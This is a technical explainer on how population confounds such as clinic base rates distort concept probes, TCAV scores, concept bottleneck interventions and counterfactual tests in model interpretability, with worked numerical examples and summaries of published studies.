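Neither method corrects for a population that the analyst left out. Of the ways Braun lists to make two sets comparable, only random assignment does so exactly. The next best approach is to match the sets on chosen features. For example, GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, was written to match an older set in how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. Sets matched this way may still differ in other features. The analyst can check for remaining population differences by retraining the population-only classifier on the matched patients with every available population variable. If it still predicts severity better than chance, the matched groups still differ in population.

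If severe patients never went to L, no weight could correct for their absence. The additive formula may also be wrong. The activations might represent severity differently for patients at H, for instance because H records more test results. If so, the severe-minus-mild vectors computed within each clinic would differ in direction by more than sampling error explains.

Removing the clinic direction from a finished vector looks like an easier remedy, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried something similar. They subtracted from each object's vector the part it shared with the vector trained on mistakes. Roads and vegetation then became much less prominent in images generated to excite the "car" vector. The researchers describe this method as a direction for future research, and the clinic example shows one way it can go wrong.

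Suppose the analyst estimates the clinic direction by subtracting the average for L from the average for H. Since 90% of H's patients are severe and 10% of L's are, the result is u_B + 0.8·u_Z, which contains severity for the same reason that the severity vector contains the clinic. Removing this direction from the severity vector, u_Z + 0.8·u_B, leaves a vector proportional to u_Z − 0.8·u_B. The contamination is as large as before but has the opposite sign, so steering toward "severe illness" would also make patients look as if they came from L. Estimating the clinic vector therefore requires matched patients too.

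### Testing the probe on unusual patients and shuffled labels

A probe that detects severity should work on severe patients at clinic L and mild patients at clinic H. Accuracy on these patients directly shows how much a probe relies on the clinic, and it ranges from 93% down to zero across the four probes in the table. AUC within a clinic does not depend on the weight the probe gives to the clinic, so it measures only whether the probe has some information about severity. A vector can therefore have a high AUC within each clinic and still be badly contaminated.

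Unusual patients are scarce, so a poor result on them may mean little. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, examine this problem for probes that detect gender and other demographic attributes in language models. In their example, a probe on the same model scores an AUC of 1.0 on pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", 0.70 on realistic text in which 70% of sentences mention no such attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer markers. They argue that the last result should be treated as underpowered, not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

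The standard deviation of the AUC for a probe with no information, tested on n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases, is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)]

With 50 severe patients from L and 50 mild ones from H, the standard error of a chance-level AUC is 0.058. An analyst who built a vector from matched patients and found an AUC of 0.55 on this group could not tell whether the vector tracks severity. The true AUC would have to be about 0.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the information. When there are too few real patients, analysts sometimes edit records to create the missing combinations.

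Other checks use meaningless labels. With thousands of activations per example and only a hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable in the training images. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to address this problem when studying what language models encode about grammar. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success may reflect memorisation rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

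An ordinary control task does not detect a probe's reliance on the clinic. Shuffling the severity labels among all 1,000 patients also breaks their link to the clinic, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores about 50% on new patients. A probe that reads only the clinic would therefore have a selectivity of 40 points and pass easily.

A better control here is to shuffle the labels separately within each clinic. H still has 90% of its patients labeled severe and L 10%, but which patients get the label is random. A probe trained on these labels scores about 90%, and the analyst can measure how much better the probe trained on the real labels does. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much of that difference could be due to chance. Passing this test shows only that the activations contain some information about severity beyond what the clinic implies. The probe with σ = 0.5 would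 pass even though it still relies on the clinic.

### Testing the probe on a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related control, in which the analyst repeats the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. The paper reports a probe that predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of a language model that had never been trained, and did so better than chance. Random weights scramble the input but do not destroy it, so words such as "terrible" still leave a mark on the activations. The proposed p-value for a finding on the trained network is

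p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 99 random networks matches the trained one, p is 0.01. Applying the test to probes eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

In the clinic example, information about a form's layout would probably survive in a network with random weights, so a probe on that network might also predict severity with close to 90% accuracy, which would expose the problem. But if the trained network had learned to recognise the clinic from subtler traces that a random network loses, its probe would be more accurate because of the clinic. The test therefore shows that training contributed to the probe's success, but not that the network learned to represent severity. The paper calls passing the test a very low bar.

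### How much correlation the methods tolerate

The formulas above assume that severity and clinic combine additively in the activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation between concepts and measured its effects using real language models. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that fixed four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then repeated some sentences in the training data so that two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together more often. They trained only the probes and sparse autoencoders on the correlated sentences, leaving the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged.

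Mueller and colleagues scored each method by finding the feature whose activation correlated best with each concept, then averaging those correlations. For probes, they used the probe's output instead. Ideally, the score would stay level as the two concepts became more correlated in the training data. The probes' score stayed level until the correlation between concepts reached 0.5 and then declined, but it remained higher than every autoencoder's until that correlation reached about 0.9. The score for SpADE, an autoencoder that makes weaker assumptions about how activations encode concepts, also stayed level up to 0.5.

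One design, SSAE, learns from the differences between the activations of paired sentences in which concepts change, and it kept its score as the correlation rose to 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right method, an analyst may not need to worry about correlates unless the correlation is nearly perfect. They add that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

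The correlation of 0.8 between severity and clinic is in the range where probes had begun to fail. The sentences were also an easy case, since a reader can tell the tense or voice of almost any sentence, while the severity of an illness may be hard to read from a record. In the logistic example, that kind of noise makes a probe rely on the clinic, so a correlation of 0.5 is not a safe limit for other data.

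Other measures showed that most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten of these features to perform its best. This suggests that steering a single feature might be too weak to change its concept but should not affect the other concepts.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature most correlated with each concept value, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. The expected concept did become more likely, but so did many unrelated ones, or they became less likely. The selectivity score (a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's) divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts:

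| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Every mean is below 1, so the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one. Each sum covers between seven and nine other values, so a score of 0.5 can result from modest effects on each. Still, an analyst who steered "science" and checked only "science" would have missed most of what changed.

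The spillover was about as large when the training correlation was 0.1 as when it was 0.9, so correlated training data cannot be its main cause. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interact. For the clinics, a vector built from perfectly matched patients could still change what the model represents about the clinic, because later layers may use a severity direction for several purposes. However, Mueller and colleagues steered autoencoder features rather than probe vectors, and they measured the effects with final-layer probes rather than in the text the models wrote.

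### What a TCAV score can reveal

The concept activation vector is a probe's weight vector, so everything above applies to it. A tiny step along the concept vector v raises the model's output for an input x, and so counts toward the TCAV score, when

S(x) = gradient at x · v

is positive. The gradient is the direction in activation space in which the output rises fastest. Only the sign of S(x) counts, which makes the score very sensitive to contamination. In the model that detects only the clinic, the gradient of the log-odds is 2.23·u_B for every patient. With v = u_Z + 0.8·u_B, S(x) is 1.79 for everyone, and severity gets the maximum score of 1. If v contained only 0.01·u_B, S(x) would be 0.022 for everyone and the score would still be 1.

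Analysts usually retrain the vector many times and test whether its scores differ consistently from those of random vectors. This helps if they use matched patients, because S(x) then varies around zero from one training run to the next and the score jumps between 0 and 1. A vector from unmatched patients scores 1 every time and passes the test. The concept "comes from clinic H" would also score 1. In a model that used only severity, both concepts would again score 1, because each vector contains some of the other, so an analyst could not use the scores to distinguish the two models.

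Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether TCAV would reveal a shortcut that the analyst had not thought of. In one task, models estimated the maturity of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. The researchers added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, children who had not reached puberty. The base rate of "pre-puberty" among training images with the signal was therefore 100%. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

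When Adebayo and colleagues tested the signal itself as a concept, TCAV scores distinguished models that relied on the tag or the stripes from normal models, but failed to do so for the blur. They then compared only the scores for six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, as an analyst who knew nothing about the signal would. For all three signals, these scores were statistically indistinguishable between the models that relied on the signal and the normal models. TCAV rarely attributed the signals to models that did not rely on them.

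They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With no explanation, the median rating for a defective model was 4. With TCAV scores, it was 3 for people who had not heard about possible spurious signals and 2 for people who had. Only the informed group with TCAV clearly rejected the defective models. An analyst who computes scores for "severe", "elderly" and "lives alone" should therefore not expect them to reveal that the model uses the clinic. To detect that, the analyst has to include the clinic as a concept and build its vector from matched patients.

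The choice of examples can also change the vector itself. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built TCAV vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, once from each of two labelled photo datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Probes detected the concepts well in both, with a mean AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated on average, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

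Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible, noting that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. These are frequencies of a concept in a dataset, not base rates of an outcome. In the additive model, a concept's vector is affected by what else appears in the images that contain it, but not by the concept's frequency. If a second pair of clinics sent 90% of its severe patients to the clinic with the *lower* readmission rate, the analyst there would get u_Z − 0.8·u_B. If u_Z and u_B have equal length and are at right angles, that vector's cosine similarity with the original is only 0.22, even though both contain the same severity direction. So what surrounds the dogs in each collection is a more likely cause than how many dogs there are, though the experiment tests neither explanation. Sampling error also lowers the similarity.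 To see by how much, an analyst repeating the comparison should first compare two vectors built from separate halves of one collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the model's training data. For the clinics, this advice conflicts with matching, because records that resemble the training data preserve the correlation of 0.8 that matching removes. The analyst needs a representative sample to measure how the model behaves on the patients it will be used for, but a matched sample to build a vector that is supposed to represent severity.

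## Checking corrections to a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model represents each concept with its own number, which a doctor can overwrite, so it doesn't need a concept vector. Overwriting the number for "severe" tests the role of severity more directly than steering along a contaminated vector, but the result depends on where the new value comes from.

### The standard test

A bottleneck model has a concept predictor and an outcome predictor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) replaced some of the predicted concept values with true ones and ran the outcome predictor again. Plotting accuracy against the number of values replaced gives an intervention curve. A rising curve suggests that experts could improve the predictions by correcting the concepts. Usually no expert takes part, and a program copies the true values from the dataset's labels.

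The order of the corrections matters. Koh and colleagues corrected groups of related concepts in random order, and on bird photographs they saw a large gain only after correcting several groups. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared random order with five other rules. On the same bird dataset, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when starting with the concepts the model was least sure about. Correcting the largest mistakes first also did very well, but a user would already have to know the true values to follow that rule.

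How much a correction helps also depends on how the outcome predictor was trained. It can learn from the true concept values (independent training), from the concept predictor's output (sequential training), or together with the concept predictor (joint training). Both papers found that corrections generally helped most after independent training, probably because the outcome predictor had learned from the same kind of values that a correction supplies. In the sequential and joint bird models, the outcome predictor takes each concept's log-odds as input. A certain "yes" has infinite log-odds, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a percentile of the log-odds instead of entering a 1.

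### Where the true values come from

The standard dataset for this test is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one annotator recorded whether each of 312 attributes was present and how certain they were. Researchers then usually replace each photograph's annotations with the majority values for its species and drop attributes found in fewer than ten species, which leaves 112. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) and Shin and colleagues both describe this practice, which began with Koh and colleagues. Koh and colleagues mention the use of class-level values as an important caveat to their results on birds.

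Every photograph of a black tern therefore has the same 112 "true" values, even if the bird in it looks different. These values depend only on the species, which is also the outcome the model has to predict. In principle, eight yes-or-no values could distinguish all 200 species, since 2⁸ = 256. During independent training, the outcome predictor receives at most 200 different lists of values, and correcting all 112 concepts gives it one of those lists again. Shin and colleagues report that the error then falls to 0%. The photograph contributes nothing to that result because the program looked up every value by species.

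A majority value is the rounded frequency of an attribute within a species, whereas a base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a population. They cause similar problems because the analyst thinks the number describes an individual when it describes a group.

### A bird that differs from its species

Shin and colleagues point out that most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Suppose 70% of black terns and 5% of common terns have black underparts. One photograph shows a black tern with white underparts. The concept predictor gives "black underparts" a value of 0.2, close to the correct value of 0, and the bird's other attributes add 1 to the log-odds that it is a black tern.

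After majority voting, every black tern in the training data is labeled as having black underparts and no common tern is, so the outcome predictor learns to rely heavily on this attribute. Suppose the predictor adds 6 × (value − 0.5) to the log-odds.

| Value of "black underparts" | Log-odds of black tern | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as predicted | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0, as the photograph shows | −2 | 12% |
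| 1, the majority value for black terns | +4 | 98% |

An ornithologist who corrected the value by looking at the photograph would make the prediction worse. The benchmark's correction fixes the prediction by recording a false value for the bird, which nobody could supply without knowing the species. A predictor trained on the annotations of individual photographs would treat white underparts as weaker evidence, changing the log-odds by log(0.30/0.95) = −1.15, and would give the black tern a probability of 46%.

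The same mistake can involve a real base rate, as with the clinics. Suppose the outcome predictor predicts readmission whenever "severe" is 1, and the chance of readmission depends only on the clinic.

| Value written in for "severe" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patient's own severity | 70% |
| The majority value at the patient's clinic | 75% |
| The majority value among patients with the same outcome | 100% |

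The second row shows a base-rate confound. Recording "severe" for everyone at H and "mild" for everyone at L describes the patients less accurately, but it raises the model's accuracy by 5 points because the labels reveal which clinic each patient attended. The third row corresponds to CUB, where the majority is taken within each outcome. Of the patients who return, 72% are severe, compared with 32% of the others, so the majority value reveals every patient's outcome.

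### Results with class values and individual values

Shin and colleagues compared models trained with and without majority voting and found that majority voting greatly reduced the error after concepts were corrected. For the black terns with white underparts, however, a correction reduced the error only if it changed the value for underpart color to black.

On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin disease images, each annotated by dermatologists, the error was still about 29% after every concept was corrected, and with three of the four training methods, corrections increased it. Majority voting can't explain the whole difference from CUB's 0%, because the datasets also differ in their tasks and concepts. In artificial data, hiding half of the relevant concepts left an error of about 13% after full correction, compared with zero when none were hidden. Letting concepts vary more within each class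 also raised the final error.

Shin and colleagues also tested corrections to attributes that the photograph doesn't show. A common practice is to set these to zero, so a bird whose wing is out of view counts as not having a black wing. They applied corrections only to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have had no effect. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern with a hidden wing, for example, no longer matched its species.

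In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) had people make the corrections. Twelve participants with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten SkinCon images and could adjust the model's concept values with sliders. Seven of them made 93 changes. In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Half had sliders, and 23 of them made 243 changes. In both studies, the correct concept values described the individual image or hand of cards.

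The participants' changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but usually did not improve the models' predictions. The exception was a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate (81.3% on its test set, compared with 98.9% for the other Blackjack model). In the skin study, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The participants' own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time if they used the sliders and 78.0% if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

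Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. That may be true, but the researchers classified 45 of the 93 changes in the skin study and 160 of the 243 in the Blackjack study as adjustments, not clear corrections of errors. People often moved a slider to see what would happen. Participants changed only two or three concepts per case on average, so the paper provides little evidence about longer series of corrections. It does not compare class values with individual values, but it shows that a curve made by copying labels may poorly predict what users will achieve.

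### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the concept scores carry information about the outcome that the concepts themselves don't contain. Suppose a bottleneck model gives "severe" these scores:

| | Clinic H | Clinic L |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Mild | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Every severity score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But a flexible outcome predictor can also identify the clinic from the exact score, which lets it predict readmission with 75% accuracy. If a doctor replaces the scores with 1 for severe patients and 0 for mild ones, the information about the clinic disappears and accuracy falls to 70%. The curve falls here because the model was using the severity score to convey information about the clinic, not because the doctor made a mistake.

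Rounding the scores before they reach the outcome predictor would reveal this, because accuracy would start at 70% and the corrections would change nothing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) instead removed concepts from the list. They reasoned that this should considerably reduce accuracy, since a single concept may reveal little about the outcome. If accuracy hardly falls, the remaining scores may be leaking. But this check can raise a false alarm. Bahadori and Heckerman masked 95% of CUB's 312 attributes and, after retraining the outcome predictor, still found what they describe as decent accuracy. The remaining scores may have leaked, or about 16 attributes may be enough to narrow down the species.

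Some models deliberately include a leak, an extra channel for information missing from the concept list. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) showed how a correct change to a concept can do harm in such a model. In a hospital version of their proof, the outcome is a score, Y = C + 3U, where C is 1 if the patient is severely ill and U is 1 if the patient has no care at home. Only severity is on the concept list. The extra channel records whether the *predicted* severity equals U, and the outcome predictor combines this record with the predicted severity to work out U.

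A mildly ill patient with no care at home has a true score of 3. The model wrongly predicts severe illness, so the channel records "same". The outcome predictor then computes U as 1 and predicts 1 + 3 = 4, which is off by 1. A doctor corrects the severity to 0, but the channel still records "same", so the outcome predictor now computes U as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 3. If the model gets severity wrong for 10% of patients, correcting those errors raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. Replacing the 3 with larger numbers increases this harm without limit.

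To measure how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues used CUB to train models with an extra channel. The models covered 80 sets of 50 attributes. The researchers replaced predicted values with the annotations of the individual photographs, in 512 random orders per model. They defined harm as an increase in the average loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right species.

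| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Largest increase along the way (mean) | Orders with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also minimises loss after full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Also penalises each harmful correction | not stated | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

With ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. These increases are small. One of 0.0198 corresponds to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to about 49%, and one of 0.0054 to a fall from 50% to 49.7%. The researchers counted any increase above 0.00000001 as harmful, so the share of harmful orders makes the problem look worse than it is. Harm was greater when the 50 attributes contained less information about the species. Shin and colleagues' models had 0% error after full correction, but they had 112 attributes and no extra channel, so the type of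 value is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Correlated concepts

Corrections can also go wrong because the concept predictor has learned to use one concept as a proxy for another. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. When two attributes in CUB were strongly correlated, the model was less accurate on photographs with only one of them than on photographs with both or neither.

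They then generated images of simple 3D shapes to control the correlation. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together in training, the model recognised the torus in 99.5% of uncorrelated test images but was right about the icosphere in only 43.1%. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, and with less data it began to fall at a lower correlation. The problem did not show up on a test set with the same correlation as the training data.

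Heidemann and colleagues trained only concept predictors and did not test corrections, but their results suggest how correlation could affect an intervention curve. A correction could help a great deal on an image with a torus and no icosphere, because it supplies what the model failed to learn. It could also do harm if a model wrongly predicts both a blue forehead and a blue crown, because correcting only the forehead leaves a description that may match no species in the training data. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even when the concept list is complete and there is no leakage.

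Giving more weight to images with only one of the two shapes helped, much as reweighting does for the clinics. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This remedy is harder to apply to birds because, with majority voting, an attribute can appear without its usual companion only if that is true of most of a species.

### Bahadori and Heckerman's repair

Bahadori and Heckerman treat the difference between a photograph's annotations and its species' average as something to remove. Their causal graph starts from the label:

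```
label           → true concept
label           → input
true concept    → input
true concept    → recorded concept
hidden variable → recorded concept
hidden variable → input
```

The hidden variable might be green surroundings that tint the photograph and influence the annotator's judgement of the bird's colour. The method is based on instrumental variables, a technique that uses a variable unrelated to the confounder to isolate the part of a relationship that the confounder does not affect. Here that variable is the label. The method has four steps.

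1. Average the recorded values of each concept for each label. If the recorded concept is f(label) + h(hidden variable) + noise, and the last two terms are independent of the label, the average is f(label) plus a constant.
2. Train a concept predictor to predict these averages from the input, instead of the recorded values. It outputs a distribution, to reflect its uncertainty.
3. Train an outcome predictor to predict the label from values drawn from that distribution.
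4. To explain a prediction, subtract each concept's average over the whole dataset from its predicted value, which removes the constant.

Bahadori and Heckerman first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. With the ordinary procedure, the estimates stayed biased no matter how many examples they added. The correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts, and in large samples it recovered them perfectly when the label and the hidden variable acted in perpendicular directions. They drew the label and the hidden variable independently, so this test could not show how the correction performs when the two are dependent.

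The CUB experiment used all 312 attributes and converted each annotation and its certainty into a value between 0 and 1. The first step then amounts to averaging these values for each species, which is majority voting without the rounding. The repair raised top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right species is among the model's five best guesses, from 39.5% to 49.3%. It also raised the average correlation, from 0.406 to 0.508, between the concepts predicted from the photograph and those predicted from the species. The higher correlation is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the repair trains the model to predict the species averages.

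Some examples support the averaging. An annotator gave a pelagic cormorant the maximum value for a green back, apparently because of reflections. The species average was 0.12, and the repaired model predicted 0.11. But the same procedure would pull a black tern with white underparts toward black. The graph treats every departure from the species average as noise or an effect of the hidden variable, so the method cannot distinguish a mistaken annotation from an unusual bird.

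### Testing the repair's assumptions

The clinics violate the assumption that the hidden variable is independent of the label. An analyst can check any recorded population by comparing how often it appears in each outcome group. 78% of the patients who return come from H, compared with 27% of those who don't. Bird photographs may also violate the assumption, since forest species appear against green backgrounds more often than seabirds do.

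The direction of causation also matters. A bird's species determines its plumage, but readmission does not cause the illness that came before it. If severity affects readmission, anything that makes patients sicker also makes them more likely to return, so it cannot be independent of the outcome.

With only two outcomes, there is a further problem. The average for each concept can take only two values, one for patients who return and one for those who don't. For "severe" these are 0.72 and 0.32. The best prediction of that average from a patient's record is

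0.32 + 0.40 × (probability of readmission)

which is 0.60 for everyone at H and 0.40 for everyone at L. A mildly ill patient at H therefore gets a higher "debiased" severity than a severely ill patient at L. The values for "elderly" and "lives alone" would also be rescaled versions of the same probability, so the list could no longer show which concept mattered. CUB's 200 species leave much more room for concepts to differ.

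### Reading an intervention curve

1. Find out whether the replacement values describe the individual case or its class. If they are class values, redraw the curve with individual annotations and plot the cases that differ from their class majority separately.
2. Try to predict the outcome from the replacement values alone. If every member of a class has the same values and the prediction is nearly perfect, the corrections give away the answer.
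3. Apply the corrections to cases whose concepts the model already predicted correctly. If accuracy changes, look for leakage or for unseen attributes set to zero.
4. Round the concept scores before the first correction. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the exact scores carried extra information.
5. Check whether the order of corrections relied on the true values, and whether a user would realistically make that many. Plot several orders as well as the average.
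6. Write in the majority value for each patient's clinic as a comparison. If it raises accuracy as much as the patient's own severity does, the gain is not evidence that severity matters.
7. Draw the curve separately for each clinic, and report the share of readmissions caught and of other patients cleared, in case the corrections only shift every prediction toward the common outcome.

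## Editing inputs to separate the causal variable from the population

Most predictive models have no list of concepts for a doctor to correct, but an analyst can still edit a patient's record and run the model again. Only a tenth of real patients are severe cases at clinic L or mild cases at clinic H. The analyst can create as many of these combinations as the test needs by editing records.

### The crossed test

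A crossed test includes every combination of the causal variable and the population, even the rare ones. For the clinics, the procedure is:

1. List the parts of a record that reflect severity, such as test results and diagnoses, and the parts that reflect the clinic, such as the layout of the form.
2. For each patient, write the three missing versions of the record, so that the same patient appears as severe and mild at both H and L.
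3. Run the model on all four versions and average the predictions for each combination.
4. Subtract mild from severe within each clinic, then subtract L from H within each level of severity.

The model that detects only the clinic gives these results:

| | Severe | Mild | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic H | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Clinic L | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Effect of clinic | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

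Editing severity does not change the prediction, while editing the clinic changes it by 0.50. The average prediction is 0.65 for real severe patients and 0.25 for real mild patients. This gap of 0.40 is the clinic effect multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the shares of severe and mild patients who go to H.

More generally, suppose severity adds s to a prediction and clinic H adds b. Then the differences between groups of real patients are

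```
severe minus mild:  s + 0.8·b
H minus L:          b + 0.8·s
```

An analyst could solve these equations for s and b without editing anything, but the answer is right only if the two effects are additive and the groups don't differ in any other way that affects the prediction. If severe patients are also older, for example, s will include an effect of age. Editing avoids this problem because the analyst compares each patient with altered copies of the same patient.

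The effects may not be additive. A model might predict 0.80 for severe patients at H, 0.50 for mild patients at H and 0.20 for everyone at L. Severity then has an effect of 0.30 at H and none at L, so the analyst should report the two effects separately.

### Causal effects and observed differences

Goyal and colleagues contrast their causal concept effect, for which the analyst sets the concept by hand, with the difference between observed groups:

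E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

There is no "do" in this formula, because the analyst sorts existing inputs by the concept instead of changing them.

Goyal and colleagues varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation in images of coloured bars and trained a network on each version. To find the true effect of colour, they recoloured the test bars and changed nothing else. The last column below shows the observed difference we would expect from a network that ignored colour and classified every bar correctly, if the two orientations were equally common.

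| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Observed difference | Expected if the network ignored colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last two columns nearly match in every row, although the true effect ranges from 0 to 0.58. For an accurate classifier, the observed difference therefore mostly reflects the dataset. The networks came to rely on colour when almost every horizontal bar was red, but an analyst could not have learned this from the observed differences.

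An experiment with photographs gave a similar result. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object onto 60% of bathroom scenes and 40% of shower scenes. The object's true effect on the trained network was 0.13, but the observed difference was 0.23. Both experiments concern how often a concept accompanies a label in a dataset, not the base rates of populations.

Explanations built from observed differences can also change when the analyst switches datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues used regression on two datasets to explain the same scene-recognition network by the objects in the photographs. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard in one dataset, but plaything and road in the other.

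### Edited restaurant reviews

Changing one concept in a piece of writing is harder than recolouring a bar and usually takes a person. For the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to change what a restaurant review said about one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The editors turned 2,299 reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the editor's goal.

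The raters also gave every text one to five stars, so Abraham and colleagues could compare how an edit changed people's ratings with how it changed BERT's output. They had trained BERT, a language model, to predict the stars.

| Edit from negative to positive | Change in people's rating | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
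| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The effects rank in the same order for the model and for people, and Abraham and colleagues describe them as well aligned, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for the model and the effect of ambiance 37% larger. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that restaurants with good service usually have good food too, so the model may have learned to treat good service as a sign of good food.

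The benchmark was built mainly to test whether explanation methods could predict how editing an input would change a model's output. Abraham and colleagues compared six methods, including TCAV, with a simple form of matching. To estimate how the prediction would change if a review praised the food, matching finds a different review that praises the food and agrees on the other three aspects, then compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. Most of the methods did worse than matching. One of them, a regression of the model's output on all four aspects, did equally well on some measures. Like solving the two equations for the clinics, it separates the effects of the listed concepts. Neither matching nor regression can adjust for a population that is not among those concepts.

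Human editing is expensive, so later researchers used language models instead. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) prompted a language model to change one concept while keeping the confounding concepts the same. On the restaurant reviews, its edits predicted the effects of the human edits better than matching did.

### Whether other concepts should change too

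*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking using a different definition of the correct answer. It specifies a causal graph and equations for each of three tasks: detecting diseases, screening job applicants and predicting violence against nurses at work. In the job task, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education, work experience and similar variables. When the researchers changed an applicant's gender, they recalculated everything that depended on it. The language model GPT-4o then wrote a new personal statement from the updated values, using the same outline and background details.

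Averaged over five models and the three tasks, the best form of matching had an error of 0.34 in its estimated effects, compared with 0.55 for edits by a language model. Matching put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time, while the edits did so 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit text much as people do, changing as little as possible. The new texts are also much longer, averaging over 300 words. Matching had the advantage of drawing its examples from the same artificial process that produced the correct answers.

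For the clinics, the two definitions of an effect give different results. Suppose a model uses only severity and predicts 0.70 for severe patients and 0.20 for mild ones. The crossed test finds no effect of the clinic. If the analyst instead moved everyone from L to H and recalculated severity, the share of severe patients would rise from 10% to 90%, and the average prediction would rise by 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. This correctly estimates the clinic's effect on predictions through patients' health, but it does not show that the model detects the clinic. An analyst who wants to know what the model responds to should hold severity fixed.

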